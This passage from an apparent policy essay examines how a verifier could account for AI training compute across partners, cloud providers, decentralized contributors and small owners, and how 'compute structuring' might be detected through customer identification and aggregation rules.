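If the partner's country has not joined, the 25.9 million chip-hours that the developer declares from the partner have no matching entry. If the verifier accepts the claim, any developer could explain away hidden chips by naming a foreign partner. If the verifier rejects it, the developer is left with 24,000 chips, which would have needed 54% utilisation. NVIDIA measured 49% in its two-site test, so an honest developer would look suspicious.

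The verifier could list the partner's chips separately as unconfirmed and leave the developer to support the claim. Since the developer chose the partner, it can insist on a contract that gives inspectors access to the partner's site, the chips' serial numbers and the records of exchanged updates. An agreement could require such a contract before the run begins, when the developer can still look for another partner.

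Without the partner's cooperation, the verifier would struggle to confirm even that the site exists. With 12,000 chips, the site is just above the smallest size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate. For smaller sites, their proposal relies on domestic authorities working with international inspectors, but a state outside the agreement has no duty to help.

The verifier is better off if the developer's state is outside and the cloud company's state is inside, because it then has the supplier's entry, though not the recipient's. It knows that a foreign developer received 25.9 million chip-hours, enough for up to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and can add them to its estimate of the chips in that developer's country.

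Rented chips can add to a country's training capacity even if no models are trained on them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that the United States monitor cloud use below the reporting thresholds, partly because an adversary could send many smaller computing tasks abroad and free its domestic chips for training. An estimate of a country's compute that left out small rentals would underestimate how much training its domestic chips could do.

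#### Export controls

Export controls on chips limit how much hardware a country can have. Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay useful despite low-communication training, because these methods change how developers combine chips without reducing the number they need. They also expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, because they can quickly adopt any method smaller groups invent. They suggest making the controls more precise by considering the memory speed of chips and the equipment that connects chips within a server, which remains important when the links between sites are slow.

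The argument about quantity is convincing, but export controls cannot account for compute on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining many weaker ones. The controls provide none of these abilities. Low-communication training makes it harder to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, because the chips no longer need to be in one place. An exported chip should therefore stay in the registry, and its operator should keep declaring the chip-hours it supplies.

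### Runs with dozens of contributors

Matching entries becomes harder when most contributors are small. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, and some may have rented their chips from a cloud company.

This run still had an organiser, Covenant AI, whose software chose which updates went into the model. Whoever makes that choice should have to declare the chip-hours received, because the organiser already has the most complete record of who contributed. Contributors would declare the chip-hours they supplied or, to save work, confirm the organiser's entry.

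The organiser and the contributors should both declare the time the chips spent working for the run, including work on updates that were later discarded. If the organiser declared only the work it used and the contributors declared all their chip-hours, their figures would disagree even though nobody had lied.

An organiser can pay rewards to a blockchain identity, but to match entries with chips it would have to identify the person or company behind each account, at least for larger contributors.

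Some projects aim to do without an organiser. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks in which anyone can join without approval, participants check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and the run continues when individual machines fail. Such a network would have no organiser to declare the chip-hours received, so each contributor would have to declare its own, and the verifier could compare the sum with the network's public record of the work. Even if the proofs showed that the work took place, they wouldn't identify who owned the chips.

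#### Exemptions for small owners

Requiring a declaration from everyone with a fast graphics card would be expensive and intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends excluding as much as possible of the hardware that could not support a large training run, to spare people such as personal computer owners. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme for similar reasons, and add that checking it would require more precise methods. Inspectors who rely on random samples and approximate measurements may be unable to tell a small violation from ordinary error.

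These are good reasons to exempt small owners from registering their chips. But low-communication training weakens the assumption that small groups of chips can't support a large run, because it lets many such groups train a model together. The organiser of a run above a certain size could therefore have to list every owner whose chips it uses, including those exempt from the registry. People who use their chips only for games or small experiments would have nothing to report.

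The exemption limit determines how many owners it would take to train a large model on exempt chips. At the 22% utilisation of the Covenant-72B run, the base example would need about 59,100 H100-equivalents for 90 days. If owners with up to 1,000 H100-equivalents were exempt, 60 of them could supply enough. Under the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, about 3,700 owners would be needed. Secretly recruiting 3,700 owners is hardly realistic, but the lower limit also requires far more registrations.

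### How large the exempt pool could be

There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how much computing power small owners have, and existing figures give only rough limits. Kryś and colleagues call for future research to produce an estimate that covers both consumer chips and small to medium-sized clusters in data centres.

Epoch AI puts the world total of data-centre chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. It also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

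Most of that remainder belongs to owners that nobody would exempt, including Chinese technology companies, xAI, national laboratories and dozens of smaller cloud companies. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so CoreWeave could run about 600,000 of them. The truly small owners must have much less than 4.6 million in total, but the published figures don't show how much less.

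The 59,100 H100-equivalents in the base example are about 0.4% of the world total. A registry that covered 99.5% of the world's AI chips could therefore still miss enough for one such run, if the owners of the missed chips could cooperate and had fast enough connections.

This total excludes consumer chips. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Baker and colleagues equate 100 gaming chips with about 33 H100s, so 280,000 modern gaming chips would equal about 92,000 H100s. Folding@home itself was only about as fast as 2,500 H100s, partly because its chips were older.

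Neither figure is a forecast for AI training. A learner for the trillion-parameter model needs at least 12 terabytes of memory, so about 375 gaming chips with 32 GB each would have to share the model over home internet connections. For models of that size, consumer chips are a much smaller concern than clusters with a few hundred data-centre chips each.

#### Whether the list of owners is short

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments can cope with multi-site training because few companies own enough chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer that fears of losing track of developers were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could follow their chip purchases, and cloud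 companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which supports this argument. But the verifier also needs a list of the main users, because OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear on a list of owners. The list of users is also short. The five developers in Epoch AI's data used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

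Transformer's other argument is now less convincing. It is that nobody could secretly connect many small sites, because the fibre would require large, visible construction projects. This is true if the sites exchange gradients at every step, but Google's low-communication run needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections can provide. Transformer itself warns that reinforcement learning could remove the need for large facilities and new fibre. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication that the effects of that shift were highly uncertain.

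The short list still seems a sound starting point for frontier models. It is less reassuring for runs of around 10^24 FLOP, because far more companies own enough chips for those.

#### Whether a verifier has to watch all computing

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, doubts that anyone can regulate AI separately from the rest of computing. He considers AI an outgrowth of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, so he thinks governing it would require awareness of "nearly all manifestations of computing", as well as controls on chips and regulation of cloud companies and software. He warns that this would restrict free expression and competition and could concentrate power to an extraordinary degree.

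Compute accounting has a narrower purpose than the one Mueller criticises because it covers only large training runs. Sastry and colleagues report that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, so a verifier could ignore nearly all other hardware. But they concede that they can't rule out large runs on linked gaming chips.

Mueller's objection is therefore too broad for a rule about models above 10^26 FLOP, but it gets stronger as the threshold falls. A rule for models of 10^22 FLOP would cover universities, start-ups and groups of hobbyists, and a verifier would have to watch many ordinary computers to enforce it. His worry about central power applies even at high thresholds. A body that matches everyone's chip-hours would know a good deal about every major developer's plans, and replacing names with customer identifiers would hide little because there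 are so few major developers.

### Compute structuring and its remedies

Any reporting limit gives a party a reason to split its work into smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" when the purpose is to avoid regulation, and compare it with "transaction structuring" in finance, where people split a payment to avoid reports meant to catch money laundering. A company that spreads a run over several sites to find enough electricity is not structuring, although its chips may do the same work. The remedies are therefore designed to recover the total compute and leave intent to an investigation.

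One remedy is customer identification, often called "know your customer", as in banking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes schemes in which cloud companies verify who ultimately owns a customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. The ultimate owner matters most for adding up chips, because two customers with different names may belong to the same developer. Each provider can make these checks fairly easily, but it can't see what a customer has rented elsewhere.

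Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, described in the same paper, providers could also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at data or code. Suppose the threshold is 70 million chip-hours and the first warning comes at a quarter of that. A customer with 12,000 H100s would trigger it on day 61 and would have used 37% of the threshold by day 90. If the developer had rented all 36,000 chips from three providers, 12,000 from each, every provider would have issued one warning by day 90, but none would have known that the developer's combined use had passed the threshold.

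The providers therefore have to share their totals with one another or with a regulator. Transformer also suggests a government programme for this. Kryś and colleagues think detecting a divided run will be difficult without such sharing. They wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and monitoring was moving too slowly.

Once the information is in one place, a rule has to specify which records to add together. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must treat several transactions as one if they know that the transactions were made by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. A similar rule for AI would add up all the chip-hours used by or for one developer, whichever company supplied them.

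A day is far too short for a training run. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would accept at most about 18 months, because a longer run would produce an outdated model. Over that period, unrelated work adds up too. A customer with about 5,300 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 18 months at 40% utilisation, even if it had only trained hundreds of small models.

Their method tries to add up only related work. It works as follows:

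1. The provider classifies each job as training, possible training or something else, based on the customer's declaration, the total compute, the speed and the network traffic. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from 10^24 operations.
2. The method adds up a customer's possible training jobs that follow one another, since one may continue the work of the last.
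3. It adds up jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data, and then combines both kinds.
4. If the total compute or the combined speed exceeds a limit, an inspector takes a closer look.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. In the base example, the limit equals the output of about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. The three-owner example uses 12,000 rented chips, more than four times that number, so the method would flag them immediately.

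Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training. But many more companies can afford 2,700 H100s than can afford a frontier run, so inspectors could have much more work than this suggests. Seferis and Fist also argue that data exchange would stay noticeable even if low-communication training cut it by a factor of 1,000, but they base this on experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters and haven't tested their method on real workloads. They acknowledge that the method would fail if parallel jobs could train with almost no data exchange, in which case they would turn to evidence from the chips themselves.

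The method also depends on the cloud companies' records, so in the three-owner example it would find only the rented chips, which supplied about a third of the 10^26 FLOP. To find the developer's own chips and the partner's, which supplied the rest, the inspector would need the developer's ledger and the partner's matching entry.
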